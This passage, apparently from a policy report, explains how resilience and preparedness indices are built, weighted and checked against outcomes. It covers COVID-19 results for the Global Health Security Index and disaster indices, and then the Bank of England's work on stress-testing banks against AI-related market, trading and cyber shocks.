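Australia's Essential Eight uses the strictest rule for combining results: an entity reaches a level overall only if it reaches that level on all eight protections. In 2025, according to IDM, 81% of entities reached Maturity Level 2 in restricting macros (small programs inside office documents), the highest share of the eight, but only 34% did so for multi-factor logins, the lowest. The overall share therefore couldn't be higher than 34%, and it was 22%. An average of the eight results would have looked much better, but an attacker may need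 only one way in. However, the rule counts an entity with seven protections the same as one with none, so the overall figure can hide a lot of progress.

The choice of average also affects governments' incentives. If country A could raise any one score by 10 points, the arithmetic mean would rise by 3.3 whichever it chose. The geometric mean would rise by 6.3 if A improved its record recovery from 30 to 40, but by only 2.2 if it raised one of its 90s to 100. The geometric mean would therefore give a minister who wanted a better score a reason to fix the weakest area.

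If scores are combined with a geometric mean, a single 0 makes the overall score 0. The scaling formula gives a 0 to whichever country is worst on an indicator, even if that country does well in absolute terms. Index makers can avoid this by starting the scale above 0, but the overall score then depends heavily on the starting point. A country with 90, 90 and the lowest possible score on three indicators would get 20 overall if the scale started at 1, and 43 if it started at 10.

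The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives its five dimensions equal weight, but penalizes a country's final score for the use of AI systems that the index classifies as an unacceptable risk. Good results elsewhere can't dilute that penalty, as they would if such use were one indicator among dozens.

### Who chooses the weights

The effect of equal weights depends on how the assessor groups the indicators. Excluding general indicators, the cyber column of Gandhi and colleagues' prototype lists two indicators of vulnerability, four of coping capacity and twelve of adaptive capacity. If every indicator counted equally, adaptive capacity would make up two-thirds of the score. If each of the three categories counted equally, it would make up one-third. The country's long-term policies, which fall under adaptive capacity, would count twice as much in the first case, even though nobody had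 decided they should.

Duplicate indicators also add hidden weight. Australia's perfect score for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping capacity and adaptive capacity, so a simple total would count it twice. The OECD suggests looking for closely correlated indicators but cautions against automatically reducing their weight. Two correlated indicators may still measure different things, so someone has to check what each one means.

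The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and assessors can collect those judgements in several ways. One is to give each expert a set number of points, say 100, to divide among the indicators, with more points going to those that seem more important. This works for up to 10 or 12 indicators, but with more than that, people have too much to think about at once. Assessors with a longer list could have the experts weight the rows first and then the indicators within each row. Opinion polls are a cheap way to collect the public's judgements.

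Gandhi and colleagues want the communities that a shock would affect to help decide which risks count most. They worry that developers could otherwise decide which harms matter. Two of the four researchers did this work while at GitHub and Microsoft, which makes their support for outside involvement more notable. A parliament could reasonably settle the weights after hearing from experts and affected groups. It should do so before anyone has seen the scores, because otherwise the argument over weights will really be about which country, region or department ranks first.

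### Checking how much the choices matter

Country A's lead on the arithmetic mean disappears if the weight on restoring records rises from 33% to 37% and the rest is split equally between the other two areas. Few experts could confidently justify choosing 33% over 37%.

In a *sensitivity check*, the assessor recalculates the scores many times with different weights, scaling methods, averages and sets of indicators, then reports how much the ranks move. If a computer picks the weights at random, with every possible split equally likely, A scores higher than B about 60% of the time with the arithmetic mean and 45% with the geometric mean. The assessor can fairly conclude that the two countries are about level overall but very different in one area. The OECD also recommends working out which choice moves the results most. If it is the weights, collecting better data won't settle the ranking.

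Checking that an index is stable can't show that its indicators were the right ones, because an index made entirely of irrelevant indicators could be perfectly stable.

### When data are missing

Suppose a country scores 60 out of 100 on two of three equally weighted indicators, and nobody has data for the third. Averaging the two known scores gives 60. Filling the gap with the average of other countries, say 75, gives 65, and treating it as zero gives 40. The true score could be anywhere from 40 to 73, a range that may be too wide to help a minister.

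The best way to handle missing data depends on why they are missing. If a country's statistics office missed a deadline, an estimate from similar countries is probably fine. If a country doesn't publish the size of its antibiotic stockpile because the stockpile is small, an estimate made the same way would overstate its preparedness. According to the OECD, no statistical test can detect this second situation. For gaps that an assessor can reasonably fill, the OECD describes filling each one several times with different plausible values, so that the final score reflects the uncertainty.

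Data can also have hidden gaps. In 2024–25, only 35% of Australian federal entities said they reported to the Signals Directorate at least half of the cyber incidents they saw, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents*.

### A score, a profile or a grade

Single scores get attention and are easy to track from year to year, but they can hide much of the useful detail. In one OECD example, Finland scored 74 and Japan 70 on a technology index. Finland had 19 points for patents and 100 for university enrolment in science and engineering, while Japan had 100 for patents and 36 for enrolment. Their governments needed quite different policies despite the similar overall scores.

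A *profile* shows the results side by side without combining them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* takes this approach to Microsoft, using 16 indicators and 21 of the company's public documents. Coverage was strongest for measures that also help sell products, such as security tools and controls on what each agent can do. It was weaker for commitments that could cost the company money, such as shutting agents down in an emergency or making up for harm to other people. A single score would have averaged the strong and weak areas together. The profile describes only what Microsoft has published, so a gap may mean the company does something but hasn't written about it.

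Profiles are harder to use when there are many countries, and readers may simply add up the columns themselves. Verbal or letter grades are a compromise. The China-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) graded 24 countries, including Australia, on 22 indicators, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each grade has fixed conditions, so the report uses no weights, and it gives no overall scores or rankings. Sixteen of the 24 countries got an S or A for setting and updating standards, but only six did for reporting AI incidents.

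Grading countries against fixed conditions also has drawbacks. To get an A for incident reporting, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of the authorities handling an actual AI incident, so a country with excellent arrangements but no incidents can't get an A. The researchers also treated a condition as unmet if they found no evidence in the sources they searched. They acknowledge that the arrangement might still exist, but a low grade could mean either that a country does little or that it publishes little.

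Verbal ratings can also make results sound better than they are. GovTech Review reports that 22% of Australian federal entities reached Maturity Level 2, while 92% were rated "effective" overall under the government's broader protective security rules in the same round of reports. Both figures may be accurate, but a member of parliament who saw only the 92% would have little idea that most entities lacked some of the basic protections. A grade should be published with its criteria, and preferably with the underlying numbers.

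### Should safeguards depend on a country's score?

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use these assessments to decide how cautious a model should be in different places, including when it should refuse a request. This has a serious flaw for cyberattacks, because the attacker and the victim are often in different countries. If 1% of a model's users live in a country with badly defended hospitals, stricter refusals there would not affect the other 99%, any of whom could attack those hospitals. Criminals inside the country could also disguise their location. The idea makes more sense for fraud in a language that few people outside a country speak, since a developer could apply stricter safeguards to that language wherever the user is.

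Stricter refusals would also affect defenders. A hospital technician and a criminal might both ask a model to find flaws in the same software. Refusing both would deprive the technician of help where specialists are scarcest, while the criminal might switch to an open-weight model. Country scores that change when an indicator's weight shifts by four percentage points are a poor basis for deciding who gets that help.

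Developers could use the assessments to decide where to offer more support. A low score for patching could lead a company to give a country's hospitals early access to a new model, or free help fixing the vulnerabilities it finds. If the score were wrong, the main harm would be that some help went to the wrong place.

A high score could do more damage, because it gives a developer an argument for weaker safeguards. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* raises the related objection that the idea of resilience can shift responsibility to the people who have to live with the technology. Microsoft's guidance on recommended uses, for example, leaves much of the responsibility for safe deployment to its customers. A developer's minimum safeguards should therefore be the same in every country, whatever its score.

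## How preparedness scores fared in the COVID-19 pandemic

A country's score should influence policy only if countries that score well come through shocks better. Checking scores against real events is called *validation*, and most national indices are never validated because the shocks they cover are rare. The Global Health Security Index could be validated almost at once, because COVID-19 was spreading around the world within months of the index's publication in October 2019.

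### What the index counts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit built the Global Health Security Index. They used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, and turned the answers into a score out of 100. In 2019, the United States came first with 83.5, Britain came second with 77.9, and New Zealand scored 54.

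| Category | Examples of what it covers | US rank | New Zealand's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Laboratory safety, immunisation | 1 | 27 |
| Detection | Laboratories, surveillance, epidemiologists | 1 | 107 |
| Response | Emergency plans, exercises, public communication | 2 | 21 |
| Health system | Hospital capacity, supplies, infection control | 1 | 32 |
| International norms | Reporting duties, cross-border agreements | 1 | 39 |
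| Risk environment | Effective government, inequality, infrastructure | 19 | 23 |

The makers did not claim that countries with high scores were safe. The world average was 40.2, and their report warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease could overwhelm countries.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has two assessment tools of its own. Governments grade themselves every year on their duties under the International Health Regulations, the rules for detecting and reporting outbreaks. In a Joint External Evaluation, outside experts assess a country in 19 areas, at the country's request. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* notes that countries with high scores on the index also tend to do well in these evaluations.

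### The early results

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on their pandemic record up to 15 May 2020. The ranking was based on the average of each country's ranks for cases, deaths and tests per head and for the share of patients who had recovered. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between this ranking and the index was −0.41, so countries the index rated as better prepared tended to do worse.

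Some of the data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, and Norway's was 0.39%, which must reflect missing records. Without the recovery column, Norway would rise from 26th to joint 12th, but the same five countries would still be at the bottom, so this flaw doesn't explain the result. A bigger problem is that countries find more cases when they test more. Iceland and Luxembourg ran the most tests per head and came 35th and 36th on cases.

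Countries with higher scores still tended to have higher death rates after the first wave. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), an article in the medical journal BMJ, found a correlation of 0.35 between countries' scores and their death rates in October 2020. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found no link and three found fewer deaths, as expected. (One study counts twice because the link reversed during the pandemic.) The seven studies are weaker evidence than seven independent studies would be, because studies like these mostly took their death counts from the same few public databases.

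Baum and colleagues offered ten explanations for the failure. In their view the index:

- largely ignored geography and international cooperation
- reflected the priorities of rich countries
- measured health systems poorly
- left out political leadership
- overlooked national context
- leaned too much on wealth
- ignored inequality within countries
- ignored social security
- ignored civil society
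- did not check whether countries would use the capacities they had.

Some of these explanations are more convincing than others. For example, the 2021 edition does score inequality. One pandemic can't show which of the ten is right, and all ten assume that the wrong-way result was real.

### Counting deaths the same way

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* that the result came largely from comparing figures that weren't comparable, because countries with good laboratories and death records count more of their dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that rich countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. At those rates, if a rich country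 and a sub-Saharan African country each lost 2,000 people per million, the first would report about 1,500 and the second about 180.

The 2023 study therefore used *excess deaths*, which are all deaths above the number expected in normal times, whatever the recorded cause. The figures covered 2020 and 2021 and came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute. Because COVID-19 mostly killed old people, the study also adjusted for age, using a *comparative mortality ratio*:

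ratio = excess deaths / Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ),

where *uᵢ* is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group *i* and *pᵢ* is the number of people of that age in the country. The bottom of the fraction is the number who would have died at American rates.

Suppose these rates are 0.05% for people under 65 and 1.5% for older people, and two countries of 10 million each have 24,500 excess deaths. In the first country, 5% of people are over 65, so expected deaths are 12,250 and the ratio of excess to expected deaths is 2. In the second, 20% are over 65, so expected deaths are 34,000 and the ratio is about 0.7. The two countries have the same number of deaths per head, but the younger one did far worse for its age structure.

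Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. After allowing for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. This is the expected direction, but a correlation of −0.39 means the score explains only about 15% of the variation between countries.

The 2024 study made the corrections one at a time, for deaths in the first 300 days of each country's outbreak:

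| Deaths counted | Change with a 10% higher index score | Change with a 10% higher WHO evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 9% more | 6% more |
| Estimated total | 1% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Estimated total, adjusted for age | 10% fewer | 15% fewer |

Only the estimates in the bottom row are reasonably distinguishable from no effect, and the estimate for the index is only barely so. Still, the same scores look harmful or helpful depending on how researchers count deaths.

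### How far to trust the correction

Three of the eight researchers on the 2023 study worked at NTI, which co-produces the index, and two of the eight, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had co-written the index reports. The paper declares no competing interests. The data are public, so others can repeat the analysis. The researchers also report that the link between scores and deaths disappeared when they replaced IHME's death estimates with those of WHO or *The Economist*, which badly weakens their case.

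For countries scoring below 40, IHME's estimates of deaths are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on official counts, and they cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many deaths as the government had reported. But most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia lack good death records, so all three models fill the gaps using other facts about each country. If those facts are also related to index scores, the model itself creates part of the correlation between scores and estimated deaths.

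Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* by using only countries with complete records, 59 in all. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers separated advanced from emerging economies, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. Advanced economies had higher scores on average (58, against 47 for emerging ones) and fewer excess deaths, so higher scores would go with fewer deaths across all the countries even if the score made no difference within either group. But with only 59 countries split into two groups, the analysis could easily miss a modest real effect.

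Higher scores went with fewer deaths mainly in places that aren't islands. Among 145 such jurisdictions, the correlation between the index and age-adjusted excess deaths was −0.53. Among 49 islands it was −0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero. The islands scored lower on average (35 versus 39) but had far fewer excess deaths (59 versus 155 per 100,000), probably because many of them could close their borders. Countries earned points on the index for not having restricted travel because of disease, and outside the islands, higher marks on that indicator went with more deaths. IHME leads the project that produced these death figures, so they don't settle IHME's disagreement with WHO. Researchers also thought of separating the islands after seeing places like New Zealand do well, so a fair test of the idea will require another pandemic.

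A score should predate the shock it is supposed to predict, but Ledesma and colleagues, Jang and colleagues and the island comparison all used the 2021 edition, which includes some capacities that countries built during the pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 2019 edition and got nearly identical results.

### Having a capacity and using it

The United States had the best detection score in the world, 98.2. By 15 May 2020, according to Abbey and colleagues' figures, it had run about 8 tests for every case it had found. South Korea had run 66 per case, and New Zealand, with a detection score of 36.7, had run 195. The comparison is rough, because countries counted tests differently and a small outbreak makes the ratio look better. But the ratio reflects the testing that countries carried out, whereas the index mostly measures the capacity they had.

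The United States had laboratories, but early rules slowed the rollout of tests, states adopted different measures, and the public got mixed messages. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* reports that 62 countries had lower comparative mortality ratios than the United States.

The index's category scores may help explain why some countries use their capacities better than others. In the 2023 study, the risk environment category had the strongest link with deaths (−0.59) and was the only one whose link held across all three sets of death estimates. Jang and colleagues found that only risk environment and early detection mattered in 2021. The health system category, which includes hospital capacity, had no clear link in either analysis once the researchers allowed for income or the other categories.

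This is only partly useful to a health ministry, which can buy laboratory equipment but can't make the whole government effective. Testing the parts separately also risks false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, 57 tests of indicators unrelated to outcomes would produce about three "significant" results by chance. Ledesma and colleagues therefore used a threshold of about 0.09% (5% divided by 57).

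### Is prediction the right test?

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues that critics have judged these tools by the wrong standard. WHO's self-assessment exists to hold governments to their legal duties, and its external evaluations help countries find gaps and attract money to fill them. The capacities they measure are "necessary, but not sufficient", because an effective response also takes good leadership and public trust, which governments can't reasonably demand of one another. The paper also argues that a single death total is a crude measure of success, since it hides differences between groups and phases of the pandemic and ignores social and economic damage.

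This is a good defence of using the scores as a list of gaps, but it still needs evidence. If a capacity is necessary, countries without it should rarely do well. Yet New Zealand ranked 107th for detection and had one of the best records in the world. Either the index missed something New Zealand had, or closing the border made up for what it lacked. A government deciding which gap to fill first needs to know which is true. The defence also doesn't justify using the total to rank countries, since a ranking implies that higher-ranked countries will cope better.

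### The same test on storms and floods

A pandemic hits every country at roughly the same time, so it provides one event to learn from. American storms provide thousands. For the five disaster indices described earlier, Bakkensen and colleagues estimated this equation:

ln L = b₀ + b₁I + b₂ ln C + b₃ ln M + b₄ ln R.

*L* is the property damage from one disaster in one county, *I* is the county's index score, *C* is the value of its property and other capital, *M* is the strength of the disaster, and *R* is how often disasters strike there. The coefficient b₁ estimates how damage varies with the score when *C*, *M* and *R* stay the same. It should be negative for a resilience index and positive for a vulnerability index.

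The indices use different scales, so it helps to convert b₁ to the effect of a score one standard deviation higher:

| Index | Measures | Change in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Community Disaster Resilience Index | Resilience | 15% less |
| Resilience Capacity Index | Resilience | 6% less |
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities | Resilience | 9% more |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) | Vulnerability | 17% more |
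| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | Vulnerability | 10% more |

The sizes are only loosely comparable because the indices cover different areas. The Community Disaster Resilience Index had the expected sign in every variation of the damage analysis. Its developers had sorted its indicators by stage of disaster, from mitigation to recovery, and had already tested it against losses. None of the equations explained more than about 10% of the variation in damage, even with storm strength included.

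Bakkensen and colleagues recommend that index makers state what an index should predict and group its indicators by service and by stage, so that others can test each group against a suitable outcome. For example, days of school closure would suit the recovery indicators. Bakkensen and colleagues consider official disaster declarations the least reliable of the outcomes they used, partly because politics influences them.

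### Validating an AI index now

Ransomware attacks on hospitals are the best place to start, because they are frequent and recovery is much the same whether or not the attackers used AI. A health ministry could validate its hospital scores in seven steps:

1. Publish the outcome and the expected direction before collecting results. The outcome might be the number of days until an emergency department again treats 80% of its usual urgent patients.
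2. Use only scores from before each attack.
3. Check that hospitals report attacks equally well, for example by comparing their reports with appointment records. Otherwise the most honest hospitals will look the weakest.
4. Adjust for the size of the hospital, the number of systems the attackers locked and the date, since attackers' tools improve.
5. Record separately whether a hospital had offline backups and whether it restored its records from them.
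6. Test each indicator as well as the total, with a stricter threshold the more tests there are.
7. Ask researchers with no stake in the score to repeat the analysis with other data.

If scores and recovery times were correlated as strongly as in the 2023 COVID-19 study, the ministry would need data on about 50 attacks for an 80% chance of detecting the link. If the correlation were only 0.2, it would need about 190, so several countries might have to pool their data. Attacks through one shared supplier would each add less information because they aren't independent. This design tests only how hospitals absorb and recover from attacks. To test resistance, the ministry would also need the scores of hospitals that attackers tried and failed to enter, or never tried.

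The CrowdStrike failure could help validate indicators of dependence on shared suppliers, including AI companies. It hit all affected organisations at once, so researchers would need to adjust little for timing, but they would have to know what share of each organisation's computers ran the software. Researchers could also run a small test of patching indicators each time CISA sets a deadline for fixing a flaw already under attack, by checking whether the agencies that fixed it fastest had fewer break-ins.

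COVID-19 can test the parts of a biological preparedness score that cover detection and care. It provides no evidence about DNA screening, and an engineered virus might spread differently. Natural outbreaks are more frequent, and a country can compare its predicted and actual detection times after each one.

Nobody can yet validate a score for loss of control this way. The few incidents so far differ too much from one another, and some, such as the false tip in Philadelphia, reflect the developer's monitoring more than the country's preparedness. Governments can still take the first two steps now by publishing today's scores and the warning and containment times they predict from them. Researchers can then check those predictions when more incidents occur.

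## Stress-testing a sector

Researchers may wait years for enough AI incidents to check a country's preparedness score. A stress test provides some evidence sooner, because a supervisor invents a shock and finds out how firms would cope with it. Finance has the most experience with these tests. Governments adopted them widely after the 2008 banking crisis, and the Bank of England, which supervises British banks, is now adapting several to AI.

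### From scenario to repair

The supervisor starts with a scenario that is *severe but plausible*, meaning bad enough to break a poorly prepared firm and credible enough that its managers can't dismiss it. If it chooses a steep fall in share prices, it then traces how the shock would reach the banks. Nervous lenders charge companies higher interest, companies cut investment and jobs, and some borrowers stop repaying. The supervisor estimates the size of each effect and gives every bank the same numbers.

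Each bank runs the scenario through its own models and reports its projected losses. The supervisor then checks whether the bank would still have a minimum level of *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital for £100 billion of loans, or 14%. If the scenario costs it £4.5 billion, it has about 9.5% left and passes if the minimum is 8%. A bank that ended with 7% would have to raise money or pay its shareholders less. The supervisor repeats the test regularly because both the banks' loans and the threats change.

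Cyber tests can use live systems instead of models. In the Bank of England's CBEST programme, specialists study how real attackers work and then try to break into a bank the same way. This can uncover weaknesses that no manager would have put into a model. But each test covers one firm, and the testers have to stop before they do real damage.

The standard for recovery is usually a time limit, which British regulators call an *impact tolerance*. Each firm lists its important services, such as payments and account access, and sets how long each could be disrupted before the harm became intolerable. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Because firms set their own limits, a bank that needs 30 hours to restore payments could pass by choosing 36 hours instead of 24. Supervisors can make this harder by comparing the limits of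 banks that offer the same service.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) warned that AI makes faster, larger and more widely shared disruption more credible. A finance industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI techniques, so that firms could test themselves. The group wrote them in 2025, before the models that surprised regulators the following spring, so a firm that passed then should probably test itself again.

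### Starting from failure

A *reverse stress test* begins with a firm's failure and works backwards to what could cause it. Suppose a bank has a 48-hour limit for restoring payments. Its records fill 90 terabytes, and it can restore two terabytes an hour from backup, so a full restoration takes 45 hours. If an attack destroyed the records, the bank would miss its limit unless it noticed and began restoring them within three hours. Doubling the restoration speed would extend those three hours to 25.5.

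This kind of test suits AI because it doesn't require predicting what attackers will be able to do. It also works for financial losses. If the bank with 14% capital loses £4.5 billion when share prices fall by 45%, it loses £0.1 billion for each percentage point. At that rate, it would reach the 8% minimum after a fall of 60%. In practice, losses would probably grow faster as more borrowers failed, so the bank would reach the minimum earlier.

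A reverse test doesn't show how likely the failure is. Managers can also choose a cause so unlikely that nobody would ask them to prepare for it, such as an asteroid. The supervisor should therefore ask managers for the easiest route to failure they can find.

### A fall in AI share prices

The three AI shocks that most worry financial regulators need different tests. The Bank's staff have examined a fall in the price of AI companies through a scenario in which investors lose confidence in AI's profits. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. British GDP falls by 2.2%, about half of it because of higher borrowing costs and about a third because of lower share prices. The Bank concluded that British banks could cope, because its 2024 and 2025 stress tests had covered economic damage at least as bad.

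This shortcut is reasonable because a bank's losses don't depend on why share prices fell, so a general test of a deep recession also covers an AI crash that causes one. The scenario is also harsher than it may look, because it implies large falls outside AI too. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If the rest of the index held steady, they would have to lose 90% of their value to bring it down by 45%.

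In the Bank's analysis, though, the markets for British and American government debt kept working, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if they had not. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that energy, government debt and AI financing risks could hit at once. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's amount. An old test is weaker evidence of resilience if banks and their customers now hold more of that debt.

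Share prices have since fallen, though much less than in the scenario. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. Another drop on 4 December left it at 24,187, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

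| | Bank's scenario | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What fell | All American shares | Nasdaq Composite |
| Size of the fall | 45% | About 12.5% |
| Time taken | 18 months | Two months at most |
| Average fall per month | 3.3% | At least 6% |

The real fall was a little over a quarter as large as the scenario's but happened about twice as fast. If the whole American market had fallen by 12.5%, and the damage were in proportion, lower share prices would cost Britain about 0.2% of GDP. Borrowing costs matter more than share prices in the Bank's scenario, so the interest rates companies pay would be a better early warning than the Nasdaq. For banks that coped with the autumn's falls, that is very little evidence of how they would cope with a 45% fall.

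The price-fall scenario also assumes that AI disappoints. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank was planning to study the opposite case, in which AI works so well that many people lose their jobs. Households and companies might then default on their loans while AI companies' shares were still rising. The July analysis left effects on jobs for later work. A bank with many mortgages to clerical workers could pass a test based on the price fall but fail one based on job losses.

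### AI traders selling together

Capital tests are poorly suited to the second shock, in which AI trading systems react to bad news in the same way and all sell at once. The supervisor normally decides how far prices fall in such a test, but in this shock the size of the fall depends on how traders respond to it.

Suppose bad news lowers prices by 1%, and every 1% fall leads AI systems to sell enough to lower prices by a further *k*%. That second fall causes more selling, and so on, for a total of

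1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k) per cent.

The total is 2% if *k* is 0.5, 5% if it is 0.8, and 10% if it is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the formula gives no finite total, and prices keep falling until buyers step in or someone stops the trading. The effect might therefore look harmless while few firms use such systems and then grow quickly as more adopt them.

No firm can measure *k* alone, because it depends on what all the others do. The Bank's *system-wide exploratory scenario* is a better model. Firms say how they would respond to a shock, the Bank adds up the responses and works out the effect on markets, and the firms respond again. The current exercise involves 46 institutions and covers private markets, where investors buy and lend to companies without using a public exchange. The Bank expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers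 Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the scenario includes a fall in AI valuations, and that AI is one option for the next exercise, though this hasn't been decided.

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability described the Bank's experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks (Breeden, 2026). The experiments aim to find which features of AI agents make them sell together. The July report describes a related project in which agents built on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. A simulation can compare a market where everyone uses the same model with one where several models are in use, which would be hard to do with real money. But the agents may not have the instructions, loss limits or human managers that a real trading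 firm would give them.

The risk is mostly in the future because trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for research and other low-risk tasks. In November the Bank's committee warned that this could change as AI spreads through trading and payments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Breeden has raised the idea of emergency stops that would limit or halt trading across a market. A test of such a stop would need to check whether traders rush to sell just before it takes effect.

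### Many firms attacked at once

Cyberattack is the most urgent of the three shocks. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey, in an August letter, called on firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once.

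The July report describes three possible futures. In the best, defenders use AI to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. In the middle one, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier, widely used software or a telecoms network disrupts many firms. In the worst, the number of unfixed flaws rises sharply and attackers use the same ones against several firms at once. The scenarios are meant to guide planning, and no bank has had to show that it would survive them.

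Even in the best future, a software fix can itself cause an outage. Suppose one fix in 500 does. A bank that installs 20 fixes a month will have such an outage about once every two years. If AI finds 20 times as many flaws and the bank installs 400 fixes a month, it will have one about every five or six weeks. An increase of this size is plausible for individual products. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. A cyber test should therefore include a bad fix as well as an attack.

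In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, said in a joint statement that boards should understand the risk of AI-enabled attacks, and that firms should fix flaws faster, check their suppliers and be able to recover quickly. The statement brought together existing messages and was not meant to create new expectations, but the existing standard may be too low. In a June speech, Breeden asked whether important firms should have a completely separate backup system, or be able to rebuild their core systems on empty machines. She also raised the possibility of one bank taking over another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks have planned to do since 2022.

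The Bank's most definite plan is to include an attack scenario involving the most capable AI models in its next sector-wide cyber stress test, in 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. An industry simulation in October covered the failure of a global cloud company, and the authorities plan to rehearse their own response to several simultaneous AI incidents in December. The Bank and other regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on cyber guidance that adds no rules.

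A yearly test may struggle to keep up, because AI's hacking abilities could grow several times over between writing a scenario in January and publishing the results in December. As with patching times, the Bank could publish how long firms took to restore each service, which would still be useful after the scenario became too mild.

### One supplier, ten banks

Suppose ten banks each have a 2% chance of an outage in a given year, and their outages are unrelated. The chance that exactly *n* of them have one is

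C(10, n) × 0.02ⁿ × 0.98^(10 − n),

where C(10, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* banks out of ten. Adding up the results for five or more banks gives about 0.00007%, or less than one in a million. If all ten banks rely on one supplier, and the 2% is the chance that the supplier fails, the chance of losing all ten is 2%. That is about 27,000 times higher, although each bank's own risk is the same in both cases.

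The danger rises steeply well before every bank uses the same supplier:

| Banks that share one supplier | Chance that five or more of the ten banks fail |
|---|---|
| None | Less than 1 in a million |
| 2 | About 1 in 120,000 |
| 3 | About 1 in 6,400 |
| 4 | About 1 in 440 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 50 |

As with the hospitals' shared supplier, a supplier that is less likely to fail could still take every bank down at once if it did. An individual bank would be right to choose the safer supplier, since its own risk would fall. Only someone responsible for the whole sector has a strong reason to worry about the shared risk.

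Most real banks are neither completely independent of a shared supplier nor completely dependent on it. A bank may use a cloud company for its website but keep payments on its own machines, or be able to switch to another supplier within hours. The 2% figures also apply only if a failure lasts long enough to matter. If the supplier recovers in an hour, every bank might stay within its time limit. A useful test would therefore switch off the shared supplier in the scenario and record how many banks exceed their limits after one hour, eight hours and two days.

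Britain now supervises some of these suppliers directly, as *critical third parties*. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury decides which companies qualify, and the Bank and the FCA oversee them. The first four were units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The companies must manage risks to the services that finance depends on, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Banks remain responsible for their own choice of suppliers.

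All four companies sell cloud computing, and Google and Microsoft also supply AI, but the list includes no company that mainly builds AI models. Leaving those companies out may be reasonable while banks can manage without a chatbot for a week. But if banks come to rely on two or three AI companies to find and fix software flaws, as the July report warns they might, the failure of one during an attack could leave many banks defending themselves by hand.

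### The argument with MPs

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, criticised the authorities for being slow. It said the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to name the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

In a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and listed the Bank's work, including scenario analysis, surveys, meetings with firms and the trading simulations. She added that the Bank was working to include AI in its cyber tests.

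| Shock | Finished by early December 2026 | Under way | Planned or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI share prices | Staff analysis, compared with earlier bank tests | Private markets exercise, which includes lower AI valuations | AI as the subject of the next system-wide exercise (undecided) |
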